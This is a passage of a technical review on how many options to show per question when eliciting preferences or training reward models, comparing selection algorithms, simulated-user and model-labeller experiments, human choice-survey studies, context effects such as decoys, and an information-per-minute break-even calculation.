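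The usual way to solve this problem is the Frank-Wolfe method. At each step it finds the set that would improve the design fastest and shifts some of the questions to it. The rate of improvement for a set is the sum of zᵢⱼᵀV⁻¹zᵢⱼ over its pairs. With 100 options, the system can calculate this term once for each of the 4,950 pairs and then score any set by addition, but it would have to score about 17 trillion sets of ten at every step.

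Thekumparampil and colleagues score only a random sample of sets at each step, at most 100,000 in some experiments, and pick the best of those. They prove that this version also converges to the best design, but not that it scores fewer sets in total. The proof assumes that a step achieves nothing unless the sample happens to include the best set, so halving the sample doubles the bound on the number of steps. In practice the method typically converged within about 100 steps.

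Lee and colleagues also collect rankings, but they choose one set of responses at a time. In the version of their method that breaks rankings into pairs, a pair scores high when the system can't predict which response the person will prefer and has little data on similar comparisons. A set's score is the sum of its pair scores divided by the number of responses. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so the system starts with the highest-scoring pair and repeatedly adds the response that raises the set's score most. It stops at k responses or when any addition would lower the score.

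If the system rates all the responses about equally good, the score is proportional to the sum of their squared distances from their average in feature space. Adding a response never reduces that sum, so in this case the set grows to size k. It stays smaller only if the system can already predict how the remaining responses would compare with those in the set.

Lee and colleagues' guarantee requires only that the set score at least as high as the best pair, which the starting point ensures. It therefore holds even if the procedure doesn't come close to the best set. But the bound improves with the size of the sets, so it shows a benefit over pairs only when the procedure adds more responses.

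### Building options from constraints

Some catalogues are defined by rules instead of a list of options. A computer shop may define its range by which processors fit which motherboards, and a travel planner may allow any route that meets certain limits. *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (Teso, Passerini and Viappiani, 2016) uses a mixed-integer linear program to construct a diverse set of options directly from such rules. The method keeps k candidate utility functions instead of a full belief. It describes each option with yes-or-no variables, so it becomes slow when options have many features or numerical ones.

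Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, keep a single estimate of the person's weights, which starts at zero. The first option in each question is the best one under this estimate. The solver chooses the other k − 1 to maximise

γₜ × (their total distance from the first option) + (1 − γₜ) × (their total estimated utility)

In round t, γₜ is 1/t, so early questions show very different options and later ones show options that the person will probably like. After each answer, the system moves its weights towards the chosen option's features and away from the average features of the others.

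If Alice picks flight D from the four, the update compares D with the average of the other three. D costs $80 and has no stops or nights in the air, while the others average $60, two thirds of a stop and two thirds of a night. With fares measured in tens of dollars, the update adds 2 to the weight on fare and subtracts 0.67 from each of the weights on stops and nights in the air. The new weights reflect Alice's dislike of stops and overnight flights, but they also favor high fares until later answers correct this.

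Dragone and colleagues prove that average regret, measured by the best option in each question, falls at least as fast as 1/√T over T questions. They assume only that people are more likely to choose better options, which is a weaker assumption than the logit model. The proof covers any way of selecting questions, and the constants in the bound depend on how informative the questions are, so it doesn't show that this rule is a good one.

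The computation needed to build a question can limit k, the number of options. In a trip-planning test, questions with four trips eventually did worse than questions with three, probably because the solver ran out of time. Dragone and colleagues suggest four or five options when each is simple, and two or three when each is large.

### Treating options as continuous

If the features can take any value, the system can improve a question by gradual adjustment instead of searching a list. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* applies this idea to EVOI. Let x₁, …, xₖ be the options in the question, and let yᵢ be what the system would recommend if the person chose xᵢ. The expected utility after the answer is the average over the sampled weights of

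Σ P(xᵢ | S, w) u(yᵢ; w)

Under the logit model this is a smooth function of all the features, so software for training neural networks can increase it step by step. A faster variant sets each yᵢ equal to xᵢ. By the equivalence theorem, this substitution is exact if people make no mistakes and approximately correct under the logit model.

The result is usually a set of imaginary products. Replacing each with the most similar real product can make the question uninformative, because the real products may differ only in a feature that reveals nothing. The method instead applies one round of query iteration, which replaces each imaginary product with the real one the system would recommend if the person chose the imaginary one. This requires only one pass through the catalogue, and with a million books the faster variant took about one second per question.

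Gradual improvement can stop at a local optimum, so the search is not guaranteed to find the best question. The system therefore runs it from several starting points. With a large catalogue, random starting points worked poorly, and the favourites of randomly drawn users worked better.

For pairs, a formula can replace much of the search. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume that each person has an ideal point in feature space and prefers options near it. Their response model makes answers unreliable when two options are nearly identical, and also when they are too different to compare. If the belief about the ideal point is a normal distribution, their method constructs a question in three steps:

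1. It centres the pair on the average of the belief, so that both answers are equally likely.
2. It separates the two options along the direction in which the belief is most uncertain.
3. It searches for the distance between them that makes the answers most reliable.

The third step is a search over a single number. The method chooses the centre before the direction and distance, so it may miss the most informative pair overall.

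With a fixed catalogue, the system has to find a real pair that resembles the ideal one. Matching each ideal option separately to a real one can change the direction of the comparison. Nadagouda and colleagues instead use the curvature of information gain around the ideal pair to measure how much less information each real pair would give. They keep the pairs with the smallest loss and calculate the exact information gain only for those. This takes less computation than calculating the exact gain for every pair, but the system still has to measure every pair once.

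### The methods compared

In the table, n is the number of options, k the number shown, M the number of samples from the belief and d the number of features. The amounts of computation leave out constant factors.

| Method | Cost | Guarantee | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every set by EVOI | nᵏ⁺¹kM | Best single question | Belief, response model and a list of options |
| Check every set by EUS | nᵏkM | Best single question without mistakes, near-best under logit | Same |
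| Greedy selection by EUS | nk²M, less with lazy evaluation | 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best value without mistakes | Same |
| Query iteration | nkM per round | 1/k of the best value without mistakes, or the greedy guarantee from a greedy start | Same, and a starting set |
| Greedy selection by information gain (Mindermann and colleagues) | About k evaluations per option in the pool | None | Belief, response model and a pool of reward functions |
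| Greedy selection of policies (Zhang and colleagues) | k mixed-integer programs | 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, for policies but not trajectories | Finite list of reward functions, model of the environment and error-free answers |
| Randomised Frank-Wolfe (Thekumparampil and colleagues) | n²d² per step, plus scoring a sample of sets | Converges to the best design, possibly very slowly | Features, and rankings that follow Plackett-Luce |
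| Greedy selection by average uncertainty (Lee and colleagues) | n²d³ + nk³d² per question | Final error shrinks as the sets grow | Same |
| Building options from constraints (Dragone and colleagues) | One mixed-integer program per question | Average regret falls as 1/√T | Linear utility and linear constraints, but no belief |
| Gradient search (*Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*) | Gradient steps that don't depend on n, plus one pass through the options | None | Belief, and features that can vary continuously |
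| Constructing a pair by formula (Nadagouda and colleagues) | Md², plus n²d² and some exact scoring for a fixed catalogue | None | Normally distributed belief about an ideal point, and k = 2 |

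## Experiments with simulated users and model labellers

A simulated user is a short program with a known utility function, whose weights the experimenter draws at random. For each question, the program calculates the utility of each option and draws an answer from a response model. The system sees only the answers, but the experimenter knows the weights and can measure the system's regret, which is how far the utility of its recommendation falls short of that of the best option. If a simulated Alice has weights (−1, −5, −3) and the system would book flight B, with a utility of −9, when the best flight, D, has −8, its regret is 1, or $10. The experimenter can measure regret after every question, then rerun the test with the same user and a different k.

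Simulations can also expose errors that the system can't detect. In one test by Mindermann and colleagues, the true reward depended on combinations of features, while the system assumed a simple weighted sum. The system's uncertainty about the reward fell, but it still behaved badly in new environments.

A simulated user can't show how long people take to answer a question or what mistakes they make. Under the logit model, a simulated user has the same γ whether there are two options or twenty. Mindermann and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that people answer larger questions just as well. Simulated systems also tend to start with better information than real ones. In their Bayesian experiments, Viappiani and Boutilier draw the users' weights from a distribution and give the system that same distribution. Mindermann and colleagues use a γ of 0.5 both to generate the answers and to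 interpret them. They warn that designers may have to tune γ in practice, because too low a value wastes information and too high a value leads the system to draw too strong a conclusion from each answer.

### Fewer questions with larger sets

Viappiani and Boutilier tested their methods on 81 artificial products, 187 student rentals, 506 houses in Boston, and randomly generated configuration problems with more than 5,000 possible products each. They averaged most results over 20 to 50 random users.

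The test on rentals used the version of the system that protects against worst-case regret, with users who made no mistakes. The system needed about 35 questions with three options each, or about 20 with five, to prove that it had found the best rental. It was already recommending that rental after about 25 and 10 questions, respectively.

The saving in comparisons is much smaller. Each answer gives k − 1 comparisons, so 35 three-way questions give 70 and 20 five-way questions give 80. The totals are 50 and 40 if we count only until the system first recommends the best rental. This is close to the pattern for error-free answers, where the number of questions needed to find the best option is proportional to 1/(k − 1).

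Larger sets can also help when users make mistakes. Çapan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Choice Model for Eliminating Feedback Loops*, simulated a user who chooses from part of a catalogue of 100 options according to the logit model. The larger the set on display, the sooner the system learned to show the user's two favourites. Saha and Gopalan's theorem concerns the worst case, so this result doesn't contradict it. The study's measure also favours large displays, because it counts only the top two options in each.

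When users make mistakes, adding options eventually stops helping. Viappiani and Boutilier asked simulated users five questions about the rentals, then built sets of different sizes and calculated the expected utility of the rental the user would choose from each. When users made no mistakes, adding rentals kept raising this value. Under logit noise, the value of the greedy set peaked at eight rentals and then slowly declined, since each new rental was another chance to choose badly. With other methods of building the set, the value stopped rising at around ten to twelve rentals.

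### Why showing everything stops working

Mindermann and colleagues used questions about reward functions to test whether it is best to show every option every time, as it might be if larger questions reveal more. In their flight-shopping task, an agent picks one of 100 flights, each described by 20 random features. In their navigation task, it moves around a 10-by-10 grid with 20 objects, some to approach and others to avoid. A simulated designer answers 20 questions by judging how each reward function would make the agent behave in one training environment. The system then applies what it has learned to 100 new environments, such as new lists of flights.

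In this experiment, the system picked the options in each question at random. Larger sets gave better results on the first question, but after as few as five questions, smaller sets did better than asking the designer to choose from all 10,000 reward functions each time.

A choice from the full set reveals only which behaviour is best in the training environment. Suppose Alice picks D from flights B, C and D. If the assistant keeps offering all three, she will keep picking D, and the assistant will never learn whether she prefers B to C. That matters when her next trip has no flight like D. If the assistant offers only B and C, her answer will show which of them she prefers.

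The problem comes from repeating the same options. When Mindermann and colleagues let the system choose different options for each question, larger sets substantially reduced cumulative regret (the sum of the regret after each of the 20 questions). They suggest starting with large sets and moving to smaller ones, but did not test this.

They also tried another way to ask about many reward functions at once. The system fixes the weights on all the features except one, and the designer sets the remaining weight, as if moving a slider. To select the question, the system treats the slider as a choice among nine positions, each a closely related reward function. These questions worked well in the simulations. A person might also find a slider easier than nine unrelated options, but both are equally easy for a simulated designer.

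### Choosing questions well

Random questions become less useful as the system learns, because they are unlikely to address the few uncertainties that remain. Mindermann and colleagues found that questions offering five reward functions, built greedily for information gain, did substantially better than random ones, and that the advantage grew during the run.

Showing the options that look best individually can be as bad as choosing at random. Viappiani and Boutilier tested this on the rentals by showing the three with the smallest worst-case regret in each question. For the first 35 questions, this reduced the system's worst-case regret no faster than random sets did, and the system needed about 50 questions to prove that it had found the best rental. In a Bayesian version, showing the three rentals with the highest expected utility worked poorly at first but gradually caught up with query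 iteration, probably because the top options resemble each other when the system has little information, but later are the few rentals that could still be the best.

Finding the best single question isn't always worth the effort. In the Bayesian tests with pairs of rentals, greedy selection did almost as well as checking every pair, and the system found the best rental after about 10 to 15 questions. In the configuration problems, choosing the pair with the lowest worst-case regret worked better for about the first 30 questions, but faster approximate methods then overtook it. Both exact searches look only one question ahead, so they don't necessarily produce the best sequence of questions.

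The system's starting information can matter more than the number of options per question. In tests on the same rentals with error-free answers, the Bayesian system, which started with the correct distribution of users' weights, needed 10 to 15 questions with pairs, while the worst-case system needed about 25 with sets of three.

The ranking of methods can change when users make mistakes. With three rentals per question and γ at 20, greedy selection found the best rental after about five questions and query iteration after about eight. With γ at 5, greedy selection needed about 12 and query iteration about 10. These averages come from only 20 simulated users, so the small difference at γ = 5 may be due to chance. On the Boston houses with γ at 5, greedy selection usually found the best house but got stuck on a worse one in a few runs, while query iteration did well. The guarantee for greedy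 selection covers the value of each question but doesn't ensure that the system eventually finds the best option.

### When the search is too hard

The benefit of a larger question depends on whether the system can find a good one in time. The table gives the average number of seconds Viappiani and Boutilier's methods took to build one question about the 187 rentals. A dash means they report no time for the exact search at that size.

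| Options shown | Worst-case regret: exact | Worst-case regret: query iteration | Worst-case regret: current solution | Expected utility: exact | Expected utility: greedy | Expected utility: query iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.52 | 1.93 | 0.69 | 2.55 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 3 | – | 1.32 | 0.34 | 97.95 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 5 | – | 1.66 | 0.46 | – | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 7 | – | 2.68 | 0.69 | – | 0.09 | 0.01 |

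Going from two options to three made the exact Bayesian search about 38 times slower but hardly affected the approximate searches. The times for the Bayesian methods exclude belief updates. An ordinary update took less than a second, but every four to eight questions the system had to draw new samples of the weights, which took 30 to 60 seconds. A user would wait much longer for this resampling than for the search.

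The search is harder when the system has to construct the options. Dragone and colleagues tested their method with 20 simulated users who answered according to the logit model. In one task, the system assembled computers from parts that could be combined in thousands of ways, and showing three computers instead of two reduced regret. The earlier method of Teso and colleagues did worse with three than with two for some of the same users, so the benefit depended on the algorithm.

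In another task, the system planned trips among ten cities, each offering some of 15 activities, and described every trip by 127 features. Asking users to choose among three trips did better than asking them to choose between two throughout the 100 questions. Asking about four trips was ahead for about the first 40 questions but eventually did worse. Raising the solver's time limit from 20 to 60 seconds per question didn't help, so Dragone and colleagues' explanation that the solver ran out of time is uncertain.

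These results only loosely support their advice to show up to five options when each is simple, because none of their experiments showed more than four. They also argue that large options are harder for people to compare. This is plausible, but experiments with simulated users can't provide evidence for it.

### Full rankings

Lee and colleagues simulated a labeller who ranks every response shown. Their main test had 100 prompts, 100 possible responses and five features. In each of 200 rounds, the system received a random prompt, showed the labeller at most K responses and obtained a ranking drawn from the Plackett-Luce model. They tested K at 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, and larger values gave better results.

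The next table compares ways of choosing what to show when K is 5. Each number is the shortfall in reward of the responses the system would have picked, averaged over all 200 rounds and 20 runs. The columns show whether the system learned from the full Plackett-Luce likelihood or broke each ranking into pairs.

| What the system shows | Full likelihood | Rank-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Five responses chosen by Lee and colleagues' method | 0.04 | 0.02 |
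| Five random responses | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| The response that looks best and a random one | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Five responses chosen by Thekumparampil and colleagues' method | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Five random responses did better than the pair, so the extra information in a longer ranking helped more than including the response that looked best. Choosing the five responses well reduced the shortfall by at least another half. The advantage of chosen sets over random ones was even larger in a harder version of the test, where most responses had features that revealed almost nothing about the labeller's preferences.

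Thekumparampil and colleagues' method comes last because they designed it for a single prompt, and here it can't use what it learns from one prompt on another. In Lee and colleagues' test with only one prompt, it did slightly better than their own method.

Rank-breaking did better than the full likelihood, although Zhu and colleagues' analysis favours the full likelihood when there are many answers. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the way the system chooses responses. To score a set under the full likelihood, the system has to average over the possible rankings, and it approximates that average with five random ones. Rank-breaking needs no such approximation. The results for random sets support this explanation, because choosing those sets involves no scoring and the two columns differ by only 0.01. The system also updates its estimate a little after each answer instead of refitting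 all the data, so Zhu and colleagues' result doesn't directly apply. Rank-breaking was also faster, taking 1.3 seconds for the 200 rounds with K at 10, compared with 6.9 seconds for the full likelihood.

The system could show fewer than K responses, and the sizes it chose suggest diminishing returns. When K was ten or less, it nearly always showed K responses. The rank-breaking version showed 20 on average when K was 30, and 22 when K was 50. This limit comes from the method's score, which doesn't include the labeller's effort. A person ranking the responses would probably want to stop well before 20.

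Lee and colleagues also ran a test with real text and a language model as the labeller. They took 5,000 prompts from each of two datasets, one with 100 candidate answers per prompt and the other with seven. A reward model built on Mistral-7B ranked the answers, while the system described each answer with 2,048 features from a different model, Gemma-2B. The reward model's scores need not be a weighted sum of those features, so the form of utility the system assumed was no longer guaranteed to be correct.

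Larger values of K, up to seven, again gave better results. With three answers per question, choosing them well rather than at random reduced the average shortfall over 20,000 rounds by about a quarter on the first dataset and about a fifth on the second. When there were only seven candidates and the system could show all of them, it showed 4.8 on average.

### Rankings from a vision-language model

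A model that labels images can misperceive them, unlike a program that draws answers from a formula. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (August 2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rank images of a simulated robot arm by how close each was to completing a task. They trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the robot to maximise that reward. The tasks were opening a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button.

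Each run had 182 rounds of feedback with four questions per round, and the system picked the images at random from the robot's earlier attempts. The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which the robot succeeded, averaged over five runs. The last column is the plain average of the three tasks. In the two-step pairwise method, the model describes both images before choosing between them, which doubles the number of model calls.

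| Feedback | Drawer | Door | Button | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 | 39 | 38 | 55 |
| Pairs, two-step | 92 | 39 | 28 | 53 |
| Rankings of 3, full likelihood | 74 | 40 | 22 | 45 |
| Rankings of 4, full likelihood | 86 | 48 | 41 | 58 |
| Rankings of 5, full likelihood | 81 | 54 | 26 | 54 |
| Rankings of 3, rank-breaking | 83 | 44 | 36 | 54 |
| Rankings of 4, rank-breaking | 84 | 52 | 45 | 60 |
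| Rankings of 5, rank-breaking | 89 | 47 | 7 | 48 |

Rankings of four have the highest average with both ways of learning from rankings, but the results vary too much between runs to establish a best size. The standard errors of the averages are about 6 to 9 points, so even the widest gap in the last column, 15 points, could be due to chance. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that at least one ranking size was competitive with the pairwise methods on each task. This comparison favours rankings because it counts only the best of the three sizes on each task.

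The experiment also does not settle whether to break rankings into pairs. For rankings of five on the button task, the full likelihood did better, at 26 percent against 7 percent for pairs. That difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.405), and none of the other eight comparisons was significant.

Under the Plackett-Luce model with equal utilities, a ranking of four provides almost four times as much information as a pair, but the robots did not clearly benefit, for several possible reasons. The drawer task left little room for improvement, since even an oracle baseline that doesn't rely on the model's judgments succeeded only 86 percent of the time. On the door task the oracle always succeeded, so the quality of the learned reward was probably the limit. The prompt also required a complete ranking even when the images were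 hard to tell apart, and a longer list contains more such cases. The choice of labeller also mattered, since the robot never succeeded at a simple reaching task in preliminary tests with a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

Katkuri and colleagues also tested whether one ranking could replace several pairwise questions. On the drawer task, a single ranking of three images per round gave a success rate of 49 percent with the full likelihood and 55 percent with rank-breaking, compared with 89 percent for four pairwise questions per round. A lower rate is expected from the Fisher information, which with equal utilities is 1.17 units for a ranking of three and 2 for four pairs. But the single ranking needed only 182 calls to the model per run instead of 728, and with five runs the difference between 49 and 89 percent wasn't statistically significant.

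Choosing the images well had a larger effect than any change in k. In a small follow-up on the same task, again with one ranking of three images per round, the system deliberately picked images from different stages of the task. The success rate over three runs was 93 percent, compared with 27 percent in the matching runs with random images. The 27 percent figure understates how well random selection did, since two other runs with random images reached 85 and 80 percent, bringing the average over all five to 49 percent.

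## Experiments with people: time, errors and the influence of other options

People take longer to answer a question with more options and may make more mistakes. The extra options can also change which of the original ones they choose. Simulated users with a fixed γ show none of these effects. Economists have studied the effects in surveys for decades, because they use choice questions to estimate what people would pay for things that have no price, such as a restored wetland.

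### Consistency in choice surveys

Economists measure how consistently people answer by fitting a logit model in which γ depends on the design of the questionnaire. A lower γ means answers depend more on chance. The variance of the random disturbance is proportional to 1/γ², so many studies report a rise in "error variance" instead of a fall in γ.

A large enough rise in error variance cancels the benefit of extra options. With options of equal utility and the same γ, a four-way choice provides 1.5 times the Fisher information of a pairwise one. Information is inversely proportional to error variance, so the two questions are equally informative if the four-way choice has 50 percent more error variance. If adding options doubles the error variance, the larger question is less informative than a pairwise one, however many options it has, even before we count the extra time it takes to answer.

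Surveys differ in how error variance changes with the number of options. In DeShazo and Fermo's *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods* (2002), it first fell and then rose as options were added, according to *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions* by Weng, Morrison and colleagues (2017). One possible reason is that a longer list is more likely to contain something that suits the person, but eventually becomes too complicated to compare. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, varied both the number of options per question and the number of questions, and found the best results with five options and six questions.

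Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, asked people in Chile to choose among trips with different times and costs. They varied the number of options, the number of questions, and three aspects of how they described the trips. All five affected how consistently people chose. A follow-up in Britain, *Effects of stated choice design dimensions on model estimates* (2010), suggests that complexity may matter less than researchers had expected.

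Questions with more options can also make people abandon a survey. *The Influence of Design Dimensions on Stated Choices in an Environmental Context* (Meyerhoff, Oehlmann and Weller, 2015) reports that people were more likely to drop out of an environmental survey when its questions had five options, the number that Chung and colleagues recommend. Dropping out also depended on people's social and demographic characteristics, so questions with many options could make the sample less representative.

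A change in how consistently people choose need not change a survey's conclusions. Neither Caussade and colleagues nor Meyerhoff and colleagues found a clear effect on willingness to pay. This makes sense because willingness to pay is a ratio of two weights. Alice would pay $50 to avoid a stop because her weight on stops is five times her weight on $10 of fare. Halving γ makes both weights look half as large and leaves the ratio at five. The estimates become less precise, but not necessarily wrong. However, Chung and colleagues found that the number of options can affect willingness to pay.

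Weng and colleagues tested this by giving different groups questions with different numbers of options. They asked residents of New South Wales, Australia, about restoring the Macquarie Marshes, a wetland that had shrunk from about 2,200 to 500 square kilometres. Each person answered eight questions, which offered the current situation and one, two or three restoration plans, depending on the group, so k was 2, 3 or 4. The plans differed in the area restored, how often waterbirds bred, the number of protected bird species, local irrigation jobs and the cost to each household. The estimated weights differed significantly between all three groups. The estimated value of a full restoration did not, though this doesn't prove that the values were equal.

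People may also have a reason to misreport their favourite when the question is about a public decision, a reason they wouldn't have when choosing their own flight. With two options, they do best by voting for the one they prefer, but with three, someone who thinks her favourite has no chance may choose her second favourite instead. Weng and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Collins and Vossler in which the researchers set the participants' preferences, so they knew the right answers. Participants departed from those preferences more often with three options than with two.

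A long list doesn't reliably put people off choosing. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 experimental conditions with 5,036 participants in total. On average, more options had almost no effect on outcomes such as motivation to choose or satisfaction afterwards, but results varied widely between studies. These outcomes are different from accuracy, and a person can be happy with a choice that reveals little about her preferences.

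### Two, three or four options for crowd workers

To compare question sizes, Sun and Dance (2012), in *When Majority Voting Fails*, gave online workers four tasks, each with six possible answers, and asked them to pick the best of two, three or four answers at a time. One task was to translate a Chinese idiom, and the others were puzzles, such as how to measure four quarts of water with a five-quart and a three-quart pail. The workers answered 1,273 questions.

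Sun and Dance fitted a separate logit model for each task and question size. Dividing the estimated strength of the correct answer by that of the strongest wrong answer gives the odds that workers prefer the correct one. If these odds are above 1, asking enough questions would lead to the right answer.

| Task | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
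| Puzzle 1 (water) | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Puzzle 2 (jelly beans) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Puzzle 3 (chickens and eggs) | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Workers preferred the correct answer in only five of the 12 cases, with no steady trend in k. The logit model fitted most of the data well when Sun and Dance looked at one question size at a time. But for the translation and the first two puzzles, they could reject the hypothesis that a single set of strengths explains the answers at all three sizes. We would expect this if the other options on the screen affect people's choices, contrary to IIA. However, in three tasks the three-way questions give a different best answer from both the pairwise and the four-way ones. It is hard to see why adding one option would reverse a preference and adding another would restore it. Differences between the workers who happened to answer each kind of question might also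 explain the pattern.

Sun and Dance also used the fitted choice probabilities to simulate ways of finding the best option. One method repeatedly asks for the best of a random set of k options, counts a loss for each option not chosen, and eliminates an option after T losses. For the same number of questions, four-way questions led to fewer errors than pairwise ones. This comparison counts a four-way question the same as a pairwise one, however long each takes to answer. With n options, the method needs fewer than T(n/(k − 1) + 2) questions. For six options and T = 16, this limit is 128 pairwise questions or 64 four-way ones. If the actual numbers fall in the same proportion, four-way questions save no time when each takes twice as long as a pairwise one.

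In a study by Huang and Perez, experts on money laundering picked the most and least risky of four customers. Huang and Perez argue that experts can spot the extremes quickly, without comparing the customers in between. They trained a model on the experts' answers about 188 artificial profiles, and it classified 89 percent of 52 test cases correctly. This shows that the format is workable, but not that four is the best number of options for people, since they chose that number from simulations.

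### Time spent on rankings

Larger questions can reveal more per minute if people rank the options. *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (Canal, Fenu and Rozell, 2019) asked online workers to rank pictures of food by their similarity to a given picture. Ranking two pictures is a pairwise question, and ranking four is a larger one. More than 7,000 workers answered 192,000 questions about 3,000 pictures. The system used the answers to map the pictures so that similar ones are close together.

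Canal and colleagues tested the maps on 1,200 comparisons they set aside. For the same total response time, rankings of four produced more accurate maps than pairwise questions. Choosing the pictures by information gain also worked better than choosing them at random. The advantage over pairwise questions may not extend to best-of-four choices, which provide much less information than rankings of four.

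In a separate test, the workers ranked up to nine randomly selected pictures. Response times rose only modestly as the number of pictures increased to six, but ranking seven or more took considerably more effort.

The rankings of four were also more coherent, meaning they agreed better with the map fitted to them (p = 0.007). Canal and colleagues suggest that additional pictures help workers see which kind of similarity matters. The way they excluded careless workers could also have contributed. They repeated one question in every batch of 25 and discarded the batch if the two answers differed. Someone answering at random would repeat a pairwise answer half the time but a ranking of four only one time in 24, so this check removes more careless workers from the ranking data.

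Informative questions can be as quick to answer as random ones. *Active Learning of Ordinal Embeddings* (2022) compared five ways of selecting similarity questions about football data. People took 9.5 seconds on average when the system used Canal and colleagues' method and 9.7 seconds when it chose at random. The other three methods took between 10.4 and 11.2 seconds. Canal and colleagues' method also gave the largest improvement in accuracy per second of response time.

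### Making questions easier to answer

A question may be hard for reasons other than the number of options. In *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks*, respondents rated the difficulty of each choice they made. The ratings depended partly on how close the options were in utility, which simple measures of complexity don't capture. This supports choosing questions by information gain, which penalises questions whose options are close in utility.

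Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal in a user study. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 people answered questions about a real robot arm. Each question showed two trajectories. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method, in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one.

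After every question, participants rated how easy it was to choose, on a scale from 1 to 7, and reported whether they could tell the options apart. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). With these questions, they also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs for the car (p < 0.05) and the tossing robot (p < 0.005). After these two tasks, participants compared the behaviour the system had learned from each set of questions and preferred the behaviour learned from the information-gain questions (p < 0.05).

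The researchers could count wrong answers only for simulated users, because nobody knew the real participants' true preferences. Across four tasks, simulated users averaged 5.1 to 6.0 wrong answers each with volume removal and 2.8 to 3.5 with information gain. An "about equal" button reduced these ranges to 2.0 to 2.8 and 1.1 to 1.7, respectively. The simulated users pressed it often, about 11 times each with volume removal and six to nine times with information gain. Every question had two options, so the study shows the value of choosing options well but did not test how many to offer.

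People also notice how long the system takes to prepare a question. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021) describes another study, in which 15 people taught a robot arm by giving one demonstration and answering 15 pairwise questions. The system took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and several participants complained about the wait.

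### How the other options change the answer

According to Kleinberg and colleagues, researchers have observed in many settings, online and offline, that people's choices depend on the other options available. One example is the compromise effect, where people favour the middle option. Two other effects can distort the k − 1 comparisons that a system infers from each answer. The numbers in the examples below are invented.

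Similar options take votes from each other. Suppose 100 travellers choose between the two nonstop flights, B ($60, overnight) and D ($80, by day). Sixty choose D and 40 choose B. The assistant then adds flight F, which is identical to D except for the airline. The 60 travellers who want to fly by day split evenly between D and F, so each gets 30 votes, while B still gets 40.

If the assistant breaks these choices into pairs, it counts 30 wins for D over B and 40 for B over D. It concludes that most travellers prefer B to D, although 60 percent prefer D. The full logit likelihood gives the same wrong odds, and collecting more answers doesn't correct them. The problem comes from pooling people with different tastes. If one traveller always prefers both D and F to B and makes no mistakes, she picks D or F, and neither answer favours B.

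A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others but not clearly worse than the rest. It can increase the share of the option it resembles. Suppose the assistant adds flight E instead of F. Flight E is nonstop and overnight, the same as B, but costs $70 instead of $60. It is cheaper than D but flies at night. Nobody picks E, but it makes B look like a bargain, and ten travellers switch from D to B. B and D now have 50 wins each, so the assistant concludes that they are equally popular, when D would win 60 to 40 without the decoy.

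A model can allow for similar options by letting their random disturbances be correlated, so that a traveller who likes D more than expected also tends to like F more than expected. This doesn't help with decoys. If B has the highest utility among B, D and E, it also has a higher utility than D. In a random utility model, adding E can therefore raise B's share only if E changes how people value the other flights.

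Adding a dominated option is useless when a person makes no mistakes and has fixed utilities, but with real people it can distort their choices through the decoy effect. A system can avoid such options or ask about B and D alone. But if a shop wants to predict what customers will buy from a page of four products, pairwise answers may mislead it, because the other products will also influence what people buy.

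A system can also try to learn how people respond to the set of options shown. Kleinberg and colleagues analyse people who order the options on a single scale, such as from cheap to expensive, and always choose the same position in each set of k, such as the middle one. They show that about n log n questions are enough to predict a person's choice from any set of k among n options. The system shows k options, replaces the chosen one with a new one, and repeats this until there are no new options left. The k − 1 options that remain are ones this person never chooses. The system then shows k − 2 of them alongside any two other options, so each answer compares only those two, however large k is.

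### A break-even calculation

We can estimate the best number of options by dividing the information in each answer by the time it takes. The following calculation uses assumed numbers, not measurements:

- Reading one option takes 5 seconds.
- Each question also takes a fixed time that doesn't depend on k, such as the time to read a prompt. The table tries 0, 10 and 30 seconds.
- Each option is equally likely to be the person's favourite.
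- Mistakes follow the constant-error model with β = 0.05, so they become more common as options are added.

With these assumptions, the information in one answer is

log₂ k + (1 − (k − 1)β) log₂(1 − (k − 1)β) + (k − 1)β log₂ β

| Options | Chance of a mistake | Bits per question | Bits per minute, no fixed time | Bits per minute, 10 seconds fixed | Bits per minute, 30 seconds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
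| 2 | 5% | 0.71 | **4.28** | 2.14 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.02 | 4.06 | **2.44** | 1.35 |
| 4 | 15% | 1.15 | 3.46 | 2.30 | **1.38** |
| 5 | 20% | 1.20 | 2.88 | 2.06 | 1.31 |
| 6 | 25% | 1.19 | 2.39 | 1.79 | 1.19 |

Pairwise questions are best if reading the options is all that takes time. Three options are best if each question also takes a fixed 10 seconds, and four are best if it takes a fixed 30 seconds. Five options are best only if the fixed time exceeds about 100 seconds. Six are never best, because the extra mistakes remove more information than the sixth option adds.

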